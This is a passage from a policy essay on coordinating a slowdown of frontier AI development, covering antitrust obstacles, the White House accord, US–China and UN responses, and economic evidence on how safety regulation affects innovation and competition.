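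METR's record at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. METR criticised the company's August risk report, which an obedient evaluator probably wouldn't have done. But Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, and a bank can't do that to its regulator.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) publicly agreed with the proposal on the day it appeared. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) also describes a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The staff wanted the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research.

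We would expect this from companies caught in a race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can sincerely want a rule for everyone that it wouldn't adopt alone. We would also expect it from companies that want to look responsible, because endorsing an essay doesn't commit them to anything until somebody turns it into a rule. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that it didn't delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

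### Responses in Washington and Beijing

The next day, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). After meeting President Xi Jinping later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" and estimated its lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

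China's government objected mainly to how Amodei had described China. In the essay, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and supported continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. In *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), Wu and Cao of the state news agency Xinhua report that a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry on 14 September about the American executives' call to slow down. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that spreading stories about threats was in nobody's interest. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

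A day later, Guo took a milder tone, saying that all countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, with the UN in the leading role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Neither answer included a promise to slow down, and China may want something in return for one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Los Angeles Times report what safety cooperation would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that, before the summit, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster demanded proof that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

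The two presidents did agree to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps are easy to agree on because a warning helps the country that receives it at little disadvantage to the sender, and neither country has to slow its AI development. Even so, a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

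### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. If four companies agree to release better models later than they otherwise would, a court could see that as a limit on output.

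Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. Felstead cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineering association that banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since many of the people at risk have no dealings with the companies. This is a legal version of the externality argument, and no court has accepted it for AI.

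The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low because there is no agreement. If the companies sign a contract with each other, the risk is high. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk is in between.

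The contract most likely to work also carries the most legal risk. Companies that promise to pause, notify each other, check each other's compliance and punish defectors solve much of the free-rider problem, but their contract contains the evidence a plaintiff would need.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue, as Huamani reports, that the companies had agreed to progress more slowly than competition would make them, so customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), don't object to the companies asking for regulation.

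The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and four executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily made one. But even a weak case can deter companies. Felstead says they could face years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, further class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy. Before the lawsuit, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (November 2025) had already reported concern inside the companies that working together on safety would attract antitrust investigations.

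Existing law gives companies some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that register their project face ordinary rather than triple damages. This would suit five developers that share the cost of a safety study. But with narrow exceptions, the protection doesn't extend to agreements that restrict a partner's other research, as a pacing agreement does. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, since the courts protect the right to petition the government.

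Several proposals would go further:

| Proposed fix | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Companies would know which safety agreements the agencies would judge by the rule of reason | It doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs |
| A waiver for certain safety conversations | Companies could discuss common standards without fear of the federal agencies | Private plaintiffs could still sue unless Congress passed it into law |
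| A safe harbour in law for approved agreements | Courts would have to accept agreements that meet set conditions | Loose conditions could shelter ordinary collusion |
| A legal duty to stop at specified danger levels | Companies would be following the law instead of making a deal | Congress has to agree on the levels |

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. An earlier article on the legal website Lawfare recommended guidance and safe harbours. Felstead considers the legal duty the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. That is reasonable for embedded evaluators, whom each company can admit on its own, but much less reasonable for a joint limit on speed.

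### The charge that pacing would create a cartel

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a joint slowdown would mainly benefit the companies that propose it. They spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and a slowdown would let them spend less without fear of being overtaken. Safety rules would also burden new companies and developers of open models, and an agreement with China would restrain the makers of cheap Chinese models. The article compares the plan to the railway cartels of the nineteenth century, which lobbied for published prices so that no member could secretly undercut the rest.

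The criticism also comes from the left. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

The critics are right that a slowdown could be profitable. In most of the race models, firms are better off when they all hold back, and they would also save money on chips. But this doesn't show that the danger is invented. An agreement to stop dumping poison in a river would keep factories from undercutting each other, and it would also make the river cleaner. So we can't judge the proposal by whether the people who proposed it would gain from it.

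Safety rules differ in which companies they hold back. Suppose every developer has to pay $20 million a year for audits. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million, so the rule protects the large company. A limit on how fast the most capable models may improve has the opposite effect, because smaller companies with less capable models can catch up while the leaders wait. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of rule. Exempting models well below the frontier from audits would remove much of the burden on newcomers.

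The railway comparison does expose a real risk that companies could use the system for verifying a safety agreement to enforce a cartel. If companies learn each other's training plans, they can also coordinate prices and release dates. An outside evaluator can reduce this risk by checking each company separately and telling the others only whether it complied. Felstead likewise supports only a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide collusion. Government approval of the terms and an expiry date would also help.

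This still leaves open who should pay the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR takes no such payment, although the article alleges personal and financial ties between its funders and Anthropic. It would be better to fund evaluators through a levy on all frontier developers, paid to a public body that chooses the evaluators, than through contracts with the companies they examine.

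### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which fits on one page. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

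- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

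The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The accord also doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan expects it to have little effect on the race.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. In the laboratory experiments, watching each other did little good without punishment, and the companies have no agreed way to punish each other. Representative Ro Khanna, who welcomed the independent auditors, wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*.

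The accord also requires little that the companies weren't already doing. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently promised to admit outside evaluators. The newsletter gives more weight to a provision that the companies will meet regularly to establish safety standards. Companies might treat this as the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted, but that would be risky. In a 1940 case about oil companies that propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that the tacit approval of government officials gave them no immunity. A president's signature on a voluntary accord is more than tacit approval, but it doesn't change the Sherman Act and can't stop a private lawsuit.

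The accord marks a political change. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, explains that Trump's officials had distrusted the leading outside evaluators because of their supposed ideology. The signatories also accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law. AI Central argues that this would favour the six companies, because they would have written the rules and would already meet them. If the rules are weak, though, they won't cost anyone much. The objection is stronger if Congress adds expensive paperwork without making models safer.

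There is little evidence of compliance so far, and it is hard to collect because the accord sets no deadlines or reporting duties. Anthropic's contract with Accenture fits the requirement for an outside evaluator. So does METR's November assessment of Anthropic, but METR began that work in August, before the accord. Neither provides much evidence about the other five companies. Kumari's *US AI accord* also finds that there is no common testing method. Without one, the public couldn't easily compare the companies even if all six published their audits.

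### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the dialogue's first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They are to summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The dialogue gives every country a place to discuss the findings. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

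The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, but a government that distrusts a report with a British secretariat may trust one from a body it helped create. Agreement on the evidence would help, since countries that disagree about the danger are unlikely to accept the same limits. But it wouldn't remove the incentive to race, and neither the panel nor the report can bind developers. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

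The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the UN General Assembly start a process on verifying frontier AI, drawing on the experience of arms control between rivals. Countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting test standards. A body with wider membership than any one alliance would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the state-run China Daily called Amodei's plan a club that had drafted its rules before announcing its guest list. The wider membership would address that complaint. But the body would need access to American and Chinese laboratories, which neither government has offered.

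China is also building its own institutions. In the summer of 2026 it launched an organisation for AI cooperation in Shanghai with about thirty countries, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes its AI work as providing public goods, but it mainly means helping poorer countries that want to build and use AI. That help is valuable, though most of it is separate from reducing the risk of catastrophe, and China can withhold it from countries it dislikes.

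### Making market access depend on safety

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can restrict which AI products are sold in their markets. One idea is for middle powers, countries with substantial economies but no leading role in the AI race, to admit only AI products whose developers meet a common safety standard. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme in which an international body would certify countries whose AI rules are good enough, much as aviation officials judge foreign regulators. Its members would refuse imports whose production used AI from uncertified countries.

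Suppose a developer would lose $5 billion by meeting the standard, mostly through delayed sales, and earns $1.5 billion in each of ten middle powers. If one country requires the standard, the developer leaves that market, because it would rather lose $1.5 billion than $5 billion. The same happens if two or three countries require it. If four do, leaving would cost $6 billion, so the developer complies, and people everywhere get the safer model.

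No country wants to go first, since it would lose the product without getting any more safety. One possible solution, modeled on the ozone treaty, is for the rule to take effect only when enough countries have signed, which in this example means four. The other six could still free-ride, but their absence wouldn't matter.

The arrangement attaches a club good, access to the members' markets, to a public good, the lower risk of catastrophe. If the members recognise each other's tests, one certificate gives a developer access to all their markets. Any number of developers can hold a certificate, but the members can deny it to one that doesn't meet the standard. That developer still benefits from the safety that others provide, but it can lose access to the markets. Olson called a private reward or penalty of this kind a selective incentive, and thought that large groups rarely act in their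 common interest without one.

The economist William Nordhaus tested a similar idea for climate policy in 2015. In his model, countries that could stay out of the agreement without penalty hardly cut their emissions. When members put a fairly small tariff on all imports from outsiders, most countries joined.

AI would be a harder case. A developer can use a dangerous model inside its own laboratories without selling it to anyone, where customs officers can't detect it. People can download open models from anywhere. If a developer does leave, the members' businesses lose a tool that their foreign competitors keep, so the threat becomes less believable as AI becomes more useful. The United States might also respond with its own tariffs.

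Some middle powers can also apply pressure through the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. Conditions on these exports could affect even models that a developer never sells abroad. They would also be much more provocative, because the buyer could lose its place at the frontier as well as some foreign customers.

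## Whether safety requirements slow innovation and reduce competition

If developers have to meet a safety standard before they can sell in a market, they will spend time and money meeting it. It is harder to say whether the standard also reduces innovation and the number of competitors worldwide. Economists have studied this question in other industries for decades, but the first legal duties aimed at frontier AI took effect only in August 2025.

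### The case against safety rules and the case for them

Markets undersupply innovation because an inventor pays the whole cost of an invention while customers and imitators get much of the benefit. Bryan and Teodoridis argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024) that overly strong AI rules would worsen this shortfall and discourage experiments. Testing and paperwork can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, which favours large companies. A delay gives foreign rivals time to catch up, and investors may move their money to countries with lighter rules. In the United States, companies also fear having to follow different rules in every state. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s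 Hands* (2026).

Keeping a useful technology off the market can also cause deaths. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, gives the example of nuclear power. Regulation arguably made it too expensive to compete, so countries burned more fossil fuel, and hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from the air pollution.

Defenders of safety rules reply that people won't use a technology they don't trust. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026), Beier and MacCarthy argue that many Americans distrust AI and that only quick action by Congress can restore their trust and let the technology flourish. One organization's accident can also set back a whole field. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators suspended the university's other gene therapy trials, and investors avoided the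 field for years. An industry's reputation is therefore partly a weakest-link good, and careful companies gain from a rule that restrains careless ones. Rules can also steer inventors towards products that do less harm.

The history of nuclear power also supports this side. Strict rules had made reactors expensive, but Italy shut down all its reactors because of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led Italians to vote against nuclear power in a referendum.

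The essay that uses the nuclear example supports some regulation. In an extract published by LawAI, a legal research institute, it argues that some policies would make AI much safer with little loss of innovation, and that governments should adopt them quickly.

A rule can also have several effects at once, so a single verdict on whether "regulation hurts innovation" hides differences between them. For example, a rule might reduce the number of new products but make the remaining ones safer, or drive out small companies without making large ones less inventive.

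### A French rule that starts at 50 employees

French labour rules require companies with 50 or more employees to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, which also gives it less reason to innovate, because successful inventions make companies grow.

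*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses data on 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007 to test whether regulation discourages invention. Larger firms are generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with patents drops among firms with just under 50 employees.

Firms of that size might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports suddenly grew. For example, a French firm that already sold cars to China gained a larger market when China began importing more cars. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1% on average, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than firms of other sizes. This is fairly strong evidence, because Chinese demand for cars doesn't depend on how many people a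 French firm employs.

They then used an economic model to estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms well above the threshold, which innovate a little less because they keep less of the gain from growing. This estimate is less certain than the drop at 50 employees because it depends on the model. It also leaves out whatever employees gain from the rules, and it measures innovation by patents, which only about 2% of the firms ever filed.

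The rules also changed the direction of innovation. The whole decline was in incremental patents, which improve slightly on existing technology. If crossing the threshold costs a firm €100,000 a year, an invention that earns €50,000 a year isn't worth it, but one that earns €1 million is. The firms shifted towards inventions that save labour, too.

However, an earlier comparison of multinational companies by Griffith and Macartney found the opposite pattern, with stronger job protection reducing radical innovation but not incremental innovation. We therefore can't conclude that regulation generally leaves breakthroughs unaffected.

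### Apps and start-ups under Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using people's data and to let people see and erase that data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's annual global revenue, whichever is higher. Because the law covers companies of almost every size, its effects show what happens when small firms have to follow complicated rules.

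*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but around 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. The rate of new app releases fell by 47%.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, so the missing apps included ones that people would have wanted. Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches also prevents some successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduces what consumers gain from apps by about a third, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

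The weak point of Janßen and colleagues' study of the GDPR is that it had no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. The law may have affected developers worldwide, since it covers anyone who serves Europeans, or something else may have happened at the same time. For example, Google had been removing apps that broke its own rules, though Janßen and colleagues think the timing doesn't fit.

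Other evidence indicates that the law probably did reduce the number of apps, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that didn't (30% against 16%), and new apps also became rarer in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

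Investors also became more cautious. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared European and American technology start-ups in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021). After the law took effect, European start-ups made 26.1% fewer investment deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 30% for start-ups up to three years old and 31% for those that depended most on data. Some of the effect faded after six months.

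A comparison like this can overstate the loss to the world. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and investors move ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals and the United States has 110, so Europe has fallen by 18% relative to the United States, although the total hasn't changed. That shift would still be bad for Europe, and it's what people mean when they say regulation pushes work abroad.

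Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, looked more closely at American investors. They compared industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. A general slump in Europe would have affected both kinds of industry, so it can't explain a gap between them. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the others. American investors also led fewer deals, which matters because lead investors choose which start-ups to back and often advise them.

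Large companies generally suffered less than small ones. The Washington Examiner's *New Federal Trade Commission regulations could protect big business* reports that recorded revenue fell 17.4% at small online shops after the law and 8.9% at larger ones. Part of this drop is only in the records, because a shop's tracking software can't count purchases by customers who refuse tracking. Small shops seem to get consent less often, which puts them at a disadvantage in advertising even if their actual sales don't fall.

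### Environmental rules and the direction of invention

In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can make companies more innovative. Pollution is often a sign of waste, such as fuel that a factory has paid for and failed to burn, and a rule can push managers to look for savings they had overlooked. Economists objected that profit-seeking companies shouldn't need a law to find profitable improvements. Porter replied that managers miss many of these improvements because their time and attention are limited.

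The "weak" version of the Porter hypothesis is that environmental rules lead to more innovation. The "strong" version is that this innovation makes companies more productive, which can offset the cost of complying with the rules. The OECD describes the evidence on both as inconclusive. In 2017, Cohen and Tubb reviewed 103 publications with more than 2,000 estimates of how environmental rules affect productivity and competitiveness. The most common result was no statistically significant effect, and the rest were a mix of positive and negative effects. Positive effects were more likely for whole countries or regions than for single companies or industries, possibly because a rule can hurt a polluting factory while helping the company that makes its filters.

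The evidence is better on the direction of innovation. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. Total innovation can still fall. For example, if an industry goes from filing 100 patents a year, 10 of them green, to filing 95, 20 of them green, its green patents have doubled while its total has fallen by 5%.

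For AI safety, how requirements change the direction of innovation may matter more than how they change the total amount. Developers already profit from making models more capable, but they earn little from protecting bystanders. A rule that requires them to show that their safeguards work could create a market for better ones, much as emission limits created a market for filters. But the rule has to reward results, because if developers can comply by filling in forms, they will mostly put their effort into the paperwork.

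### Testing medical devices before they go on sale

Most privacy and labour rules let a company sell its product while it complies. Medical device rules often require approval before sale, so they are a better guide to laws that would make AI developers wait.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. The riskiest, class III, need clinical evidence and a long review. Makers of class II devices usually have to show that their device resembles one already on the market, while makers of most class I devices have to do little more than register the factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, getting a device through the process cost an average of $75 million for class III and $24 million for class II.

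*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lower class, where review is less strict, with similar types that it didn't move. After a move from class III to class II, as with some soft contact lenses, patents and applications to sell new devices rose by 140% to 315%. The number of companies entering the device market for the first time rose by 600%. The largest gains came from small companies with little experience of the FDA, which suggests that strict review had protected established companies.

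These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* notes that in an earlier version of the study, the number of new devices per year rose by 2.3 from a base of 0.5. That is a 460% increase, but only from one new device every two years to about three a year.

The safety results are more surprising. Serious accidents and injuries rose slightly after devices moved from class III to class II, though this could be chance, and fell after devices moved from class II to class I. Rogers thinks one reason for the fall is that companies with class II devices could defend themselves in court by saying they had followed the FDA's rules. When they lost that defence, they had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, as we would expect if small ones can escape large claims by going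 bankrupt. Fiedler found the accident results in the earlier version noisy, with estimates for moves out of class III that varied in sign, so they are less certain than the results on innovation.

The FDA also relaxed the rules only for established types of devices, whose dangers doctors and engineers already understood. Rogers finds that relaxing rules early can increase risk, while relaxing them later can encourage innovation without making devices less safe. Frontier AI models are at the early stage, since every new generation can do things nobody has seen before.

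Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied newer and riskier devices called coronary stents, which are small mesh tubes that hold open a blocked artery. Between 2004 and 2013, European approval required evidence that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it worked, which usually meant a large clinical trial. European doctors therefore had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors. New stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier.

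But European doctors knew less about the stents they used. Researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those approved in the United States. While a stent was going through an American trial, European doctors' use of it grew and became steadier. Neither change occurred with other stents. American rules in effect produced a public good, because manufacturers paid for the trials the FDA required and European doctors could read the results for free.

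Grennan and Town estimate that the American rules were close to the best balance between speed and information, and that longer testing would have raised total benefits in Europe by 5% to 8%. If doctors could learn as much from monitoring after approval as from trials, at no extra cost, the gain would be 19%. These figures apply to one kind of device and leave out stents that companies never developed because of the rules, but they show that a rule can delay products and reduce choice while leaving patients better off.

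How much safety requirements slow innovation also depends on the details of the approval process. Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waits 7.2 months (34%) longer than those that follow, which adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The delay has little to do with how novel the technology is, and it shrinks when the FDA publishes objective guidelines. The first company in effect teaches the regulator how to judge such devices at its own expense, and its competitors benefit. Clear published tests would reduce this free-riding, and for AI they would also help the developer that is first to reach a new level of capability.

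### What the first AI safety laws require

The table lists three laws that put safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a draft bill from the US House of Representatives. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's size.

| | Who has to comply | Main duties | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
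| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | All: technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Above the threshold: safety tests, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 |
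| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if they earn over $500 million a year | All: a report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents to the state. Large developers: a published safety plan | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds like California's | A published safety plan, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
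| House draft bill | Frontier developers that earn over $500 million a year | A published safety plan, disclosure of risks before release, and an independent audit every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

None of the three laws makes a developer wait for a government to approve a new model. They mostly require developers to test, plan and disclose, which many developers had already promised to do. The European rules go furthest because they also require developers of the largest models to reduce the risks they find. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the EU published in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

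The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. These were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The proposal left the safety duties for general-purpose models in place.

In the United States, the main dispute is whether federal law should override, or "preempt", state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws they considered onerous, but by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*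 (2026).

The House draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from regulating how companies build AI, though states could still regulate how people use it. In return, large frontier developers would have to give licensed auditors full access to their records, staff and systems. Both the ban on state rules and the audit requirement would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

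Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that it is still unclear what they will do about AI, and that states may act faster than Congress.

The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens developers is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. New York amended its law before it took effect to bring it closer to California's, so a developer can write one safety plan for both states. If state laws diverge, each new one will add costs without necessarily adding safety. A federal law could prevent that, but preempting similar state laws without replacing them would save developers little and remove their safety duties.

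### Estimates of what compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's costs come from 2021, when it was still a proposal and had no rules for general-purpose models. Researchers working for the European Commission estimated that a company starting from nothing would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality management system required for high-risk uses. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes new technology regulation, used the Commission's research to predict that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth.

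Some of the Commission's researchers objected that this misused their figures. The highest costs applied only to companies not already doing any of the required work, and the researchers expected only about a tenth of AI systems to count as high-risk. Both estimates are predictions about a draft, and neither measures the cost of the safety rules for frontier models.

Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture, which works out at $200 million a year, is a better guide to the cost of close supervision. That amount is 40% of revenue for a developer that has just reached California's $500 million revenue threshold. A smaller developer would presumably need a smaller contract. But a law that required evaluation on anything like that scale would need a higher threshold, or would have to let companies pay in proportion to their revenue.

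### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small developer

Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year whatever a developer's size, and that each developer would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit. The rule could apply to everyone, or only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue:

| Yearly revenue | Profit without the rule | Profit if everyone must comply | Profit if only large developers must comply |
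|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | −$5 million | $5 million |
| $400 million | $40 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| $600 million | $60 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $2,000 million | $1,990 million | $1,990 million |

If every developer must comply, the smallest makes a loss and probably closes, while the largest is barely affected. If a threshold exempts the smallest developer, it keeps its profit and gains an advantage over larger rivals.

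But the threshold creates the same problem as the French one. A developer with $495 million in revenue makes a profit of $49.5 million. If it grows to $505 million, it has to comply, and its profit falls to $40.5 million. It needs $595 million in revenue to regain its earlier profit. A government can avoid this by phasing the duties in as revenue grows. If the cost rose steadily from zero at $500 million in revenue to $10 million at $1 billion, each extra dollar of revenue would bring 10 cents of profit and only 2 cents of compliance costs, so growth would always increase profit.

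This matters less for frontier developers than for French manufacturers. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $595 million in about three months, so it is unlikely to give up its ambitions to avoid one bad quarter.

A more serious weakness is that revenue doesn't measure danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could build a dangerous model while earning little revenue. California partly addresses this problem by imposing some duties on every developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. But computing power is also an imperfect measure, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Since protection against misuse is a weakest-link good, exempting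 small developers protects competition but reduces safety somewhat, unless the exemption depends on what their models can do.

### What has happened to AI releases and investment

There is little direct evidence on how these laws have affected AI development. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and it covers so few companies that researchers can't compare them with similar companies it leaves out. Large technology companies' capital spending plans for 2026 show that total investment hasn't collapsed. That rules out a dramatic effect from California's law, but spending might have been slightly higher without it.

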